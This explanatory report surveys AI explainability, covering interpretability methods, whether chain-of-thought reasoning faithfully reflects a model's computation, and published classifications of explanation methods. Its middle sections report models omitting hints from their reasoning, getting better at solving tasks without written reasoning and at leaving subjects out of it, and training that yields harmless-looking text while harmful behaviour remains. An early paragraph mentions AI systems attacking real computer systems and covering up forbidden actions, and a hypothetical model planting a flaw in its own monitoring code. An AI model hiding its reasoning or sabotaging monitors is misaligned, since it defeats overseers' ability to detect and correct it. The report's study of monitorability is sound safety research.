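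Nanda's team had also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features much as transcoders do. At first they measured how well the features reconstructed the activations, and learned little. They learned more by testing the method on practical tasks. It was good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but simpler methods did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Nanda argues more broadly that researchers easily fool themselves, and that a task with a measurable result makes this harder.

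Lindsey and colleagues had argued the opposite, in favor of open-ended tracing. They said that testing a guess about a mechanism may be easy, but someone has to make the guess first, and that gets harder as models become more complex. Few people would have guessed that the model reaches 95 by two paths. They also acknowledged that their method was not ready to certify a model as safe, because it would probably miss important computations. Both sides can therefore agree that tracing is a good source of hypotheses, but they disagree about whether completeness is a sensible goal.

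Anthropic has since moved closer to Nanda's position. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had shifted from fully decomposing networks towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is also studying models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions.

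In an investigation, judging explanations by their usefulness only partly answers Méloux and colleagues. Two conflicting explanations can be equally useful, but investigators may need to know which is correct. Nanda imagines catching a model that has put a serious security flaw into the code that monitors it. Developers would respond very differently if the model had done this deliberately than if it had simply been confused. If both explanations fitted the evidence, the investigators would need further tests for which the two predict different results.

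## When a language model writes out its reasoning

The easiest evidence to obtain of why a language model did something is the model's own written account. Anyone can read it without training a second network or tracing activations. How much the account explains depends on how it was produced, and there are three kinds that look alike but are produced differently.

The first is written reasoning, which the model produces before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the longest side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, and then that the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. Each time the model adds a piece of text, it runs again on everything written so far, so the 13 it has already written can help produce the 30.

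The second is a justification written after the answer, often because somebody asked for it, so it can't have helped to produce the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 is an example. Barez and colleagues count this explanation among the failures of written reasoning, but it is weak evidence about text that comes before an answer.

Models also add justifications without being asked. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, had three raters read the language model GPT-4's responses to 200 instructions. At least two raters found an explanation in 137 of the responses, and 86 of those contained illustrations such as examples. Their example of an illustration explains that 12 divided by 4 is 3 because four people sharing a pizza cut into 12 pieces get three each. This helps a pupil understand division but doesn't describe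 how a computer divides.

The third kind is a summary of reasoning that the developer hides from users. Even if the hidden text is accurate, the summary may not be. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that language models can leave out or invent causes when they put other explanations into plain words, and a model that summarises reasoning could make the same mistakes.

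| Dimension | Reasoning before the answer | Justification afterwards | Summary of hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Getting the answer right, then debugging and monitoring | Deciding whether to trust the answer, or learning from it | Following the work and deciding whether to trust it |
| Form | Sentences, sometimes thousands of them | A few sentences | A few sentences |
| Audience | Developers and monitors, if anybody | Whoever asked | Users |
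| Relation to the model | Partly built in, because the answer may depend on it | Extracted, by running the model again | Extracted from the written reasoning |
| Level of abstraction | Steps and concepts of the task | Steps and concepts of the task | The same, in less detail |

All three come from the AI system itself, but that doesn't make them built-in explanations. People read a built-in explanation directly from a model that is simple enough to understand, and a network with billions of weights is too complex for that, even if it produces sentences. Written reasoning comes closest, because a line that the model goes on to use is a real step in its computation, though the computation between lines is still hidden.

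Published classifications treat written reasoning differently. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) describe one earlier survey that lists chain of thought as a way of prompting a model and another that lists it as a local explanation, alongside attribution scores. Herrewijnen and colleagues use the term "self-explanations" for both reasoning before an answer and justifications after it. None of these labels indicates whether the text had any part in producing the answer.

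### The hint experiments

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer by adding a hint to a question. They first ask the model a multiple-choice question without the hint and record its answer, say B. Then they ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. They keep only the questions where the model switches to the hinted option, and check whether its new reasoning mentions the hint.

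The rate is calculated only from the answers that the hint switched. If the hint switches 40 answers out of 100 and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40, the rate is 25%.

In an early test, published in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues began their prompts with example questions whose options were reordered so that the right answer always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the new question too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' written reasoning contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

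Those models reasoned in writing because the prompt told them to. Later models learned to reason at length during training, so people hoped their written reasoning would be more reliable. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) lists the kinds of hint used in this line of research. Some are opinions from the user or an expert. Others are marks next to the right option, or an answer left in the metadata (labels in a file that people don't normally read).

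The rates vary a lot between studies. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 39% of the time in one study and 59% in another, by James Chua and Owain Evans. Chua and Evans found a rate of 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's training in reasoning, so the training seems to help. But because the rate depends on the set of hints as well as the model, neither figure for R1 measures the share of its reasoning that is faithful.

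Some switches may also have nothing to do with the hint's content. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and that removing a comma can change an answer. If a model switches to C for such a reason, its reasoning doesn't need to mention the professor, but the experiment still counts the omission as a failure.

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced Haiku's addition, also traced how a hint affected its reasoning. They gave the model a trigonometry problem along with the hint that the answer was 4. Haiku wrote a derivation in which a cosine came out as 0.8 and led to the answer 4. The traced activations showed that it had worked backwards from the hinted answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8.

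### The case against calling it an explanation

Barez and colleagues first published their argument in July 2025. They accept that written reasoning often improves answers and helps people communicate with a model, but they object to treating it as sufficient evidence of how the model reached its answer. They set four conditions for treating it that way, which the triangle problem can illustrate.

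For written steps to explain a model's answer, each step must be relevant. If the model is finding the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5 cm, 12 cm and 13 cm, changing the 13 to 14 should change the perimeter too. The conclusion must also depend on the steps. If the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" and the model copies 32 without mentioning that line, the steps about the triangle were not the real reason for the answer. The text must be complete enough to include every critical cause, though not every multiplication the model performs, and the reasoning in the steps must be sound.

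The last condition, soundness, fits badly with the others, because a model that reasons badly and writes down that reasoning has still given a faithful account. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly required, although they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. The other three are more useful. They also cover a fault that the hint experiments miss, in which a model writes that the longest side is 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. Someone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

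One likely cause is that a network does many things at once, while a text has to describe them one after another. The network may also have several routes to the same answer. Researchers led by Tamera Lanham deleted the line "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. The line may have been irrelevant, or the model may have switched to another route once the line was gone. In the second case, the deletion test would make the line look less relevant than it was.

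Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, a central method or safety argument depended on the reasoning being faithful. Among papers on medical AI, the share was 14 of 35 (40%). These numbers are approximate because GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, but they suggest that the mistake of treating written reasoning as faithful is common in medicine, where it could do the most harm.

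### Whether silence about a hint is a false report

Zaman and Srivastava reply that leaving something out is different from misreporting. Any description of a network's computation in sentences has to omit most of it, and the omitted part may include the hint. They repeated the usual experiment with three small models and found that the reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where a model switched its answer, then examined those omissions more closely.

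One test replaced the reasoning with three dots and had the model answer again. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have affected the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of the failures in many settings, and in 60% for one model when the hint was a black square next to the suggested option.

Another test separates two ways in which a hint can act. It can affect the answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let $p(x,c)$ be the probability that the model chooses the hinted option after question $x$ and reasoning $c$, and let the subscript $h$ mark the versions produced with the hint. Then, averaged over the questions,

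$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

Suppose that the model chooses C with probability 0.1 when there is no hint. Adding the hint to the question but keeping the reasoning written without it raises the probability to 0.3, a direct effect of 0.2. Removing the hint but using the reasoning written with it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, an indirect effect of 0.4. The hint therefore acted mainly through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions it.

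For the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, so the written reasoning influenced the answer. But it doesn't help a reader who wants to know why the model chose C, because it moved the model towards the professor's answer while giving other reasons for that answer. This is close to what critics mean by rationalisation.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses would mention the hint. When Google's small model Gemma 3 was given the professor hint, the chance was close to 0.9 for 16 responses. They take this as a sign that the models often leave out the hint only because they have to be brief.

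That figure offers limited reassurance. If each response had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it would be $1 - 0.87^{16}$, or about 0.89. But someone who read only one response would find no mention of the hint 87% of the time. For the metadata and black-square hints, extra samples made little difference in the small models, so those omissions are hard to attribute to brevity.

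The language model that judged whether each text mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it missed 69% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of their tests using only texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. Their evidence supports only the claim that reasoning which omits a hint may still have influenced the answer. They do not say that all written reasoning is faithful. Barez and colleagues now cite their warning that hint tests can overstate how unfaithful it is.

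### Tasks that require writing

A model can follow a professor's suggestion without writing anything down, because doing so takes hardly any computation. A hard problem can require written reasoning, because the network computes each piece of text in a fixed number of layers, and in the usual design a result from the last layer can get back to the first only as written text. If a calculation has too many successive steps for those layers, the model has to write down intermediate results. The written reasoning is then part of the computation, and a reader can watch for problems in it.

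Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning may be more faithful on harder tasks for this reason, and suggest finding out which tasks these are. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls reading the reasoning a promising but imperfect way to oversee AI systems, and warns that developers could lose it. The argument about harder tasks shows that the text must carry information, but not that the words carry it in their ordinary meaning.

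How much protection written reasoning gives depends on how much a model can do without writing, and that ability had grown quickly by December 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

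A Chinese news story, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives AISI's figures. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. (The minutes measure how hard the problems are and have nothing to do with how long the model took.)

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar result with a wider set of tasks. It roughly estimates that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. A precise estimate is difficult because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

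So when a task takes a person half an hour, the model's written reasoning is no longer guaranteed to be informative. Longer tasks might still guarantee it, but a long task can consist of many short decisions, and the model may not need to write about any one of them.

Models are also getting better at controlling this text. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented their lack of control as reassuring. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better at leaving a subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figure for how often models leave subjects out in ordinary use. Still, when a subject is missing from a model's reasoning, a reader can conclude less from that than they could a year earlier.

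OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, investigates the causes of both changes. Models get better at reasoning without writing when their basic training improves their text prediction, and some changes to the network's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and training on text written by other models can both give a model more control over its reasoning. These are ordinary ways of improving a model, so the researchers expect written reasoning to become less informative as models become more capable.

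OpenAI had already seen this in its own product. According to the technology news site The Stack, the documentation for GPT-6 Astra reported "a substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor the model through its reasoning. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper on monitoring and worked at OpenAI when it released Astra, wrote that the method "has no good substitute now".

### What the text is good for

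A user deciding whether to trust the answer about the triangle can check each line. The lines show that the perimeter is 30 cm even if the model didn't use them to reach its answer, so the text works as an argument even if it fails as an explanation of the model. It works less well as an argument when the reader can't check the steps. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. Correct reasoning about one triangle also gives the user little reason to trust the model's answer to the next problem.

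A developer debugging a system needs to know the actual cause of an error. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a sign, while the written reasoning reports no obstacles. Engineers who believed the text would look for the fault in the wrong place. A suspicious line in the text is still a good place to start, but engineers would need to change the input it mentions and rerun the system to see whether that input mattered. An input the text doesn't mention could also be the cause.

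A person or AI system monitoring a model for trouble doesn't need a complete account of every answer. It is enough if signs of trouble often appear in the written reasoning, and a stated plan to break a rule is worth investigating even if nobody can prove that the plan caused the action. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reading the reasoning worked substantially better than looking only at actions and final outputs in almost every setting tested. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one while being easier to monitor, though this requires more computing.

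Developers learn much less when a monitor finds nothing concerning in a model's written reasoning than when it finds something. If they reward reasoning that looks harmless, finding nothing can become even less informative. Bowen Baker and colleagues found that such training can produce harmless-looking text without removing the harmful behaviour.

Herrewijnen and colleagues proposed in July 2026 that researchers should also judge self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions and take effective action. A medical model might present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. Researchers could test whether such explanations help by comparing doctors who see them with doctors who do not, measuring the quality of their decisions, how long they take and how often they wrongly overrule the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues have not run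 such a trial.

They describe this standard as an addition to faithfulness, since nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This claim seems too strong for their own medical example, because a doctor who checks the evidence against the patient's records can use that evidence even if the model reached its view in another way. The claim is right for a person who wants to contest a decision, because disputing a reason the system never used will not change the outcome.

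Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, describe an imaginary clinic in which fluent text gives people nothing to act on. Staff have to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. At first they use a score: 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a protein that signals heart damage), 0.5 for being over 65, and −1 for a clear cause unrelated to the heart. Patients with at least 2 points see the specialist. One patient with an abnormal trace who is over 65 scores 1.5, so the nurse knows that the decision depends on the troponin result.

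The clinic then adds a chatbot, which recommends the specialist and cites the patient's age and heart trace. The physician asks what it would recommend if only the troponin result changed. The chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture. Its reasons are medically sensible, but the physician still doesn't know whether to wait for the laboratory result.

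## Seven methods under several published classifications

Surveys also classify explanations other than written reasoning in different ways. Speith (2022) compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that propose or discuss classifications of explanation methods, and found that they often put the same method in different categories (*A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*). The eleven were not a systematic sample, but Speith considers them representative. Six of the classifications that Speith knew of appeared in 2021.

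Speith found only three distinctions that all the papers share. The first is between built-in and extracted explanations, and the second is between local and global ones. The third divides extraction methods into those that work on any model and those that need a particular kind, such as a neural network.

### Four ways to build a scheme

Some schemes sort methods by how they work. Samek and Müller's has one category for methods that alter the input slightly and record the output, and another for methods that use the model's structure, for example by computing gradients. A third category, "meta-explanation", covers methods that combine many explanations into one, as researchers did when they sorted the horse classifier's heat maps into four strategies. Speith thinks such a scheme is most useful to people who want to develop new methods.

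Other schemes sort methods by their result. McDermid and colleagues group them by whether they give the user importance scores for the input features, a surrogate model or a set of examples. This suits someone choosing a method for an application, who often knows what kind of explanation the users need but doesn't care how the method computes it.

A conceptual scheme classifies each method on several separate dimensions, such as whether it is local or global. Anyone can add a dimension without rebuilding the rest, so these schemes give a good overview of the field and adapt easily to new purposes.

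The mixed schemes first divide methods by whether the explanation is built into the model or extracted from it, then by whether the method works on any model or only a particular kind. Finally, they sort methods into four categories: simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. Speith recommends the papers that use these schemes to newcomers because they cover so many methods, but warns that the list is misleading because its categories overlap. LIME fits all four because it imitates the classifier with a simpler model, scores the patches of a photograph, colours them in, and explains one output.

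Two of the mixed schemes also do not allow for visual or local explanations among the methods that need a particular kind of model. Gradient maps are a counterexample because they require access to a neural network's internals and produce a picture that explains one output.

### Where the seven methods landed

Speith compares seven popular methods. Five have already appeared: LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, TCAV and counterfactual explanations. The other two explain neural networks by working backwards from the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the units that contributed to it, layer by layer, back to the pixels. DeepLIFT does something similar with the difference between the network's activations on the real input and on a reference input.

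| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller | Vilone and Longo (output format) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Surrogate model | Simplification | Feature importance (perturbation) | Surrogate | Mixed |
| SHAP | Feature-oriented | Feature relevance | Feature importance (perturbation) | – | Numerical |
| Integrated Gradients | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (gradient) | Local perturbations | Visual |
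| DeepLIFT | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (perturbation) | Use of the model's structure | Visual |
| LRP | Pixel-based | – | – | Use of the model's structure | Visual |
| TCAV | Concept model | – | – | Meta-explanation | Numerical |
| Counterfactuals | – | Local | Example-based | – | – |

Some of these disagreements are only about wording. Belle and Papantonis call building a surrogate "simplification", so three of the four papers that classify LIME by something other than its output format agree about it. Speith dislikes the term "simplification" because it could also mean simplifying the original model, which a different group of methods does. The labels for SHAP also differ only in wording.

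McDermid and colleagues label LIME "feature importance", which describes its output. This doesn't contradict the other labels, because "surrogate" describes how LIME produces that output.

Counterfactuals are similarly hard to classify. They are local because they concern one decision, and example-based because an altered applicant who would have been approved is an example. Belle and Papantonis call them local in their overview but discuss them in the section on simplification, which makes three placements in two papers. TCAV is a "concept model" in its level of abstraction, because it explains a label in terms of human concepts such as stripes. It is a "meta-explanation" in its procedure, because it combines results from many pictures into one score. In all these cases, the papers put values from different dimensions on one list and then had to choose one for each method.

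The classifications of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients are harder to reconcile, because two papers both sort them by how they work and still disagree. McDermid and colleagues classify DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and Integrated Gradients as gradient-based. Samek and Müller put Integrated Gradients with the perturbation methods and DeepLIFT with those that use the model's structure.

The likely reason is that each method does both things. Integrated Gradients runs the network on a series of altered inputs between the baseline and the real one, and collects a gradient from each run. DeepLIFT compares the real input with a different one, but calculates the contributions by passing them back through the layers. Neither placement is clearly wrong, because the two categories are not exclusive.

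### Speith's repair

Speith proposes a combined scheme that keeps the conceptual approach's dimensions and adds separate ones for how a method works, what it produces and its output format. A method can have several values on one dimension, so LIME can be both a surrogate and a source of feature scores. Speith also suggests a searchable database of classified methods and a series of questions that would lead users to a suitable method.

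Under this scheme, counterfactuals and TCAV both produce "feature relevance", but counterfactuals use the model's existing features while TCAV uses concepts that the user defines. The scheme removes the disagreement but hides a difference that matters to the explanation's reader. A counterfactual gives a change that would have been enough to alter the decision, but it need not show which feature mattered most. In the invented loan refusal, an income of €54,000 would have reversed the decision, although missed payments had counted most against the applicant.

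The combined scheme has no dimension for purpose or audience. This is reasonable for a classification of methods, because a method has neither until somebody uses it. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to help graduate students judge a classifier and to help people with no machine learning training repair one.

The five dimensions therefore sort explanations better than they sort methods. All seven methods extract explanations from trained models, so relation to the model does not separate them. Form separates them only loosely, since the same output can be presented in different ways. Vilone and Longo list SHAP's output as numerical, for example, but software often draws the scores as bars. Level of abstraction sets TCAV apart, but for the other six it depends mostly on whether the data consists of concepts people use, such as an applicant's income, or lower-level features, such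 as single pixels.

### Dimensions that other schemes add

In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2019) list more than 30 properties that the makers of a method should report, sorted into five groups: functional, operational, usability, safety and validation. The list includes close equivalents of purpose, form, audience and relation to the model. Level of abstraction corresponds partly to what they call the explanation's domain, which describes whether an explanation uses the model's original features or translates them into something else, as LIME does when it replaces pixels with patches.

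Sokol and Flach's list also covers properties that are easy to forget, such as how much an explanation reveals about the model or its training data. A lender would want to know this, because three counterfactuals were enough to work out the invented lender's whole approval rule. But a reader can't keep 30 properties in mind, and Speith objects that a list this long no longer gives an overview. It works better as a checklist for one method, and Sokol and Flach filled in a sheet for LIME as an example.

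Several schemes classify explanations by which part of the system's history they cover, which is not one of this report's five dimensions. Sokol and Flach distinguish explanations of the data, the model and a prediction. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, distinguish six components: the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output, the model's quality and the channel of communication. They match these to three groups of users (domain experts, data analysts and data scientists) and supply 112 questions these users might ask. They criticise most research for explaining only the output.

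Sheh and Monteath make a similar distinction, which they call depth. An "attribute" explanation describes how the model used the input, while a "model" explanation also covers how training produced the model. They give the example of a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A heat map might show which part of the turtle caused the mistake. An explanation that also covered the training data might suggest where else the system would make the same mistake.

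This is a gap in the five dimensions. The asthma curve in the pneumonia model described the model accurately, but doctors also needed to know that the hospitals had sent asthma patients to intensive care. Level of abstraction doesn't capture the difference, because both facts are about patients and treatments.

Sheh and Monteath's other two dimensions, source and scope, are more familiar. Source is similar to relation to the model. Scope separates explanations that justify particular decisions from those that teach someone about the system more generally. The three dimensions are hard to keep apart, and Sheh and Monteath themselves swap the labels for depth and scope when they discuss accident investigations and legal compliance. Their paper went online in February 2026, but it cites nothing later than 2018 and does not consider language models.

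### Sorting by standard of success

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, objects to all schemes that describe methods, and instead sorts methods by how their success should be judged. Yao adds a fourth level, the system's role in society, to Marr's three levels of analysis. Explanations can then concern either the mechanism or its social setting, and either a particular output or general behaviour, which gives four types.

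| Type | What it should achieve | Yao's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Find what in the model caused a particular output | Heat maps, LIME, Shapley values |
| Explication | Make an output understandable to a person | Interface design, "what-if" tools |
| Expectation | Show how the model will generally behave | Readable models, tests of robustness |
| Role | Justify using the model for this job at all | Human review, risk controls, regulations |

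Yao compares diagnostic explanations to the flight recorder of a crashed plane. The recorder shows the state of the plane just before the accident, but an investigation also has to consider the crew, the maintenance and the rules, and recommend how to prevent another crash. The types also depend on one another, since an explication that people understand still needs a diagnosis to make sure it is true.

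This approach usefully stops people from defending a method by the wrong standard. Doctors' high ratings of a heat map, for example, do not show that it has found the cause of an output. The placement of methods is less convincing. Yao lists LIME as diagnostic, yet the husky experiment tested whether LIME helped people notice a fault, which is closer to the standard for explication. The standard depends on how people use LIME, so Yao's types classify purposes better than methods. The last type also includes things, such as regulations, that few people would call explanations.

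*Position* (Biecek and Samek, 2024) divides explanations into only two cultures, RED and BLUE. Wojciech Samek also co-wrote the earlier scheme with three facets. The names come from computer security, where a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses and a blue team defends it. Developers use RED explanations mostly during training, and these should be faithful even if they are complicated. BLUE explanations are for customers or patients once a model is in use, and should be simple. Biecek and Samek believe that researchers have neglected RED explanations, partly because reviewers expect every new method to be tested on ordinary users.

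They know that many applications fit neither culture, and chose two over "five or ten" because two are easy to remember. The division works well as a complaint about research priorities, but as a classification it combines purpose, audience, timing and quality in one choice, when these often vary independently. The customer refused a phone contract was a BLUE reader with a legal purpose, but the EU's highest court required her explanation to be faithful as well as intelligible. A regulator checking a lender also has a legal purpose but needs the formula and the records, which are RED material.

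### Recording steps instead of labels

Zhong's framework, GFGE (October 2026), does not assign each method a label. Many newer methods are hybrids that fit several labels. For example, one method for explaining recommendations computes Shapley values to find the most influential features, then searches for a counterfactual that changes those features. It is both an attribution method and a counterfactual method, but neither label shows that the search depends on the Shapley values.

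GFGE instead labels each step with one of five roles. A step can interpret the data, read something directly from the model, record the model's outputs, carry out additional analysis, or select and present findings for a particular audience. Roles can repeat and come in any order. In the recommendation example, the attribution and the search are both additional analysis, and running the model on the altered features records outputs. GFGE also records each finding's source, assumptions and limitations, and marks any missing step as unresolved.

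This approach separates explanations that a classification by form would wrongly group together. Two explanations may consist of the same printed rule, even though a person read one directly from the model, a list of rules that makes the predictions, and the other came from a surrogate tree. The surrogate's rule is the product of additional analysis and may not match what the model does. A reader needs the record to tell the two explanations apart.

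Describing a method with GFGE takes effort, because somebody has to study how the method works first. GFGE is also unsuitable for a quick overview. The five dimensions describe what kind of explanation a method gives and whom it is for, and GFGE adds where the explanation came from.

### Whether the dimensions are independent

Two dimensions are logically independent if every value of one can occur with every value of the other. They are statistically independent if each value of one is just as common whatever the value of the other. The dimensions of a useful classification need to be close to logically independent, but they don't need to be statistically independent.

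Speith considers the dimensions of the conceptual schemes "mostly independent". One exception is the distinction between methods for any model and methods for a particular kind of model, which applies only to extracted explanations. Sheh and Monteath's scheme has three dimensions with two options each, and they argue that decision trees and similar rule-based models can supply explanations of all eight resulting types. An explanation can even combine features that seem contradictory. For example, a service robot asked why it took the long way round a building might reply that Fred told it to go that way last week. The reply is about how the robot learned its behaviour, but a separate process might have made it up afterwards to fit the robot's records.

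A decision tree may need many rules to express a simple comparison, however. If the right answer depends on whether one measurement is greater than another, a tree that can only compare each measurement with fixed numbers has to approximate the diagonal boundary between the answers with many small steps. Sheh and Monteath say the resulting rules are about as informative to a person as the weights of a neural network.

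Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, provide evidence about which combinations people use. They studied research on explaining models that process text, in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops such models, and in fields that apply them, such as medicine and social science. They retrieved 14,676 papers from an academic search engine and used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to screen and label them from their titles and abstracts. It selected 2,009 as relevant and labelled each by type of explanation, the part of the system explained and several other properties. One of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand and found that more than 90% of the labels for each property were correct.

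The papers go up to 2024. The table gives the share of papers from 2023 and 2024 that used each type of explanation, split by whether the paper used a large language model (LLM).

| Type of explanation | NLP, no LLM | NLP, with LLM | Other fields, no LLM | Other fields, with LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in ordinary language | 10.9% | 30.8% | 6.2% | 48.7% |
| Mechanisms inside the network | 10.6% | 15.2% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
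| Attribution, except LIME and SHAP | 37.4% | 19.4% | 41.9% | 24.3% |
| LIME or SHAP | 6.3% | 3.3% | 17.5% | 4.3% |

Papers outside NLP rarely explain internal mechanisms, whether or not they use an LLM. Explanations in ordinary language are common in the non-NLP papers that use an LLM, but not in the rest. The dimensions are therefore far from statistically independent, at least if a paper's field is a fair guide to its audience. Calderon and Reichart acknowledge that it is only a rough guide, because some researchers in medicine develop models and some in NLP do not.

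Scope also varies by field. Local explanations appeared in 66.5% of the healthcare papers, compared with 25% of the neuroscience papers. This makes sense, since patients want to know about their own diagnosis, while neuroscientists want to know how language works in general.

Calderon and Reichart conclude that people who don't develop models care less about their internals. Neuroscience is an exception, since 64% of its papers used probes (as the Alzheimer's study did), often to compare a network's activations with brain activity. Convenience may also explain much of the pattern. Calderon and Reichart say that many researchers outside NLP choose SHAP and LIME because the software is familiar and well documented. A language model can explain itself when given a one-line prompt, while tracing its internal features takes specialist tools and access to its weights. A low figure in the table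 may therefore reflect what people can easily do rather than what they need.

Some of the correlation comes from how the labels are defined. Calderon and Reichart count every explanation that a language model writes of its own output as built in, including justifications written after the answer, so ordinary language and being built in always go together in their data. If they had counted those justifications as extracted, form and relation to the model would have looked more independent.

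### Impossible combinations and unused ones

A few combinations can't occur. Calderon and Reichart point out that a method with access only to inputs and outputs cannot explain a model's internal mechanisms. In the small networks that computed XOR, for example, two quite different procedures gave the same output for every input, so someone who could only run the network couldn't tell which procedure it used.

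A network with billions of weights also can't, by definition, have a built-in explanation at the level of single weights, because nobody could read it. But people can read the weights of a small model. Doctors could see the negative weight for asthma in the logistic regression and understand what was wrong with it, so even the lowest level of abstraction is not only for developers.

The form of an explanation also limits what it can show. Sokol and Flach note that a chart can show only three dimensions, or four with animation. Plotting two input features and their combined effect on the risk takes three. The pneumonia model combined at most two features, and a doctor could not have read a combination of five from a graph.

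Other combinations are possible but rare. Only 2% of the papers Calderon and Reichart reviewed explained outputs through concepts instead of the raw text, although TCAV had used concepts for images years earlier. Calderon and Reichart think such explanations would help non-experts, because scores for every word of a long document are overwhelming. They cite the apartment experiments in support, although simpler models did not lead to better decisions in those experiments. Explanations based on causal inference were also rare, at 5.2% of papers in NLP and 1.9% in other fields.

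A classification can help researchers find such gaps. Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, merged the schemes of more than 50 surveys into one, partly to reveal combinations that researchers had barely tried. But a place in a scheme can be empty for several reasons. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* arranges methods in a branching series of questions and puts a question mark wherever its software toolkit has no method. Researchers would still have to find out whether a method exists elsewhere, whether one is possible, and whether anyone would want it.

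### Whether classifications help anyone

Most of these schemes are meant to help people choose a method. For that to work, different people would have to classify the same method in the same way, and people who used the scheme would have to choose better than those who did not. There seems to be no published test of either condition.

The closest evidence comes from other tasks. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, sorted 312 papers that introduced explanation methods and put the results on a website that people can filter, much like the database Speith wanted. Two reviewers agreed substantially on whether 81 papers belonged in the review, but that is easier to decide than what kind of explanation each method gives. In their check, Calderon and Reichart compared a language model with only one person, who had helped design the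 categories.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) measured agreement more directly by giving seven language models the same instructions and the same 186 claims to classify. One task was to distinguish claims that a network's activity is associated with something from claims that it causes something. This tests how consistently AI systems classify researchers' claims, and people classifying methods might be more or less consistent.

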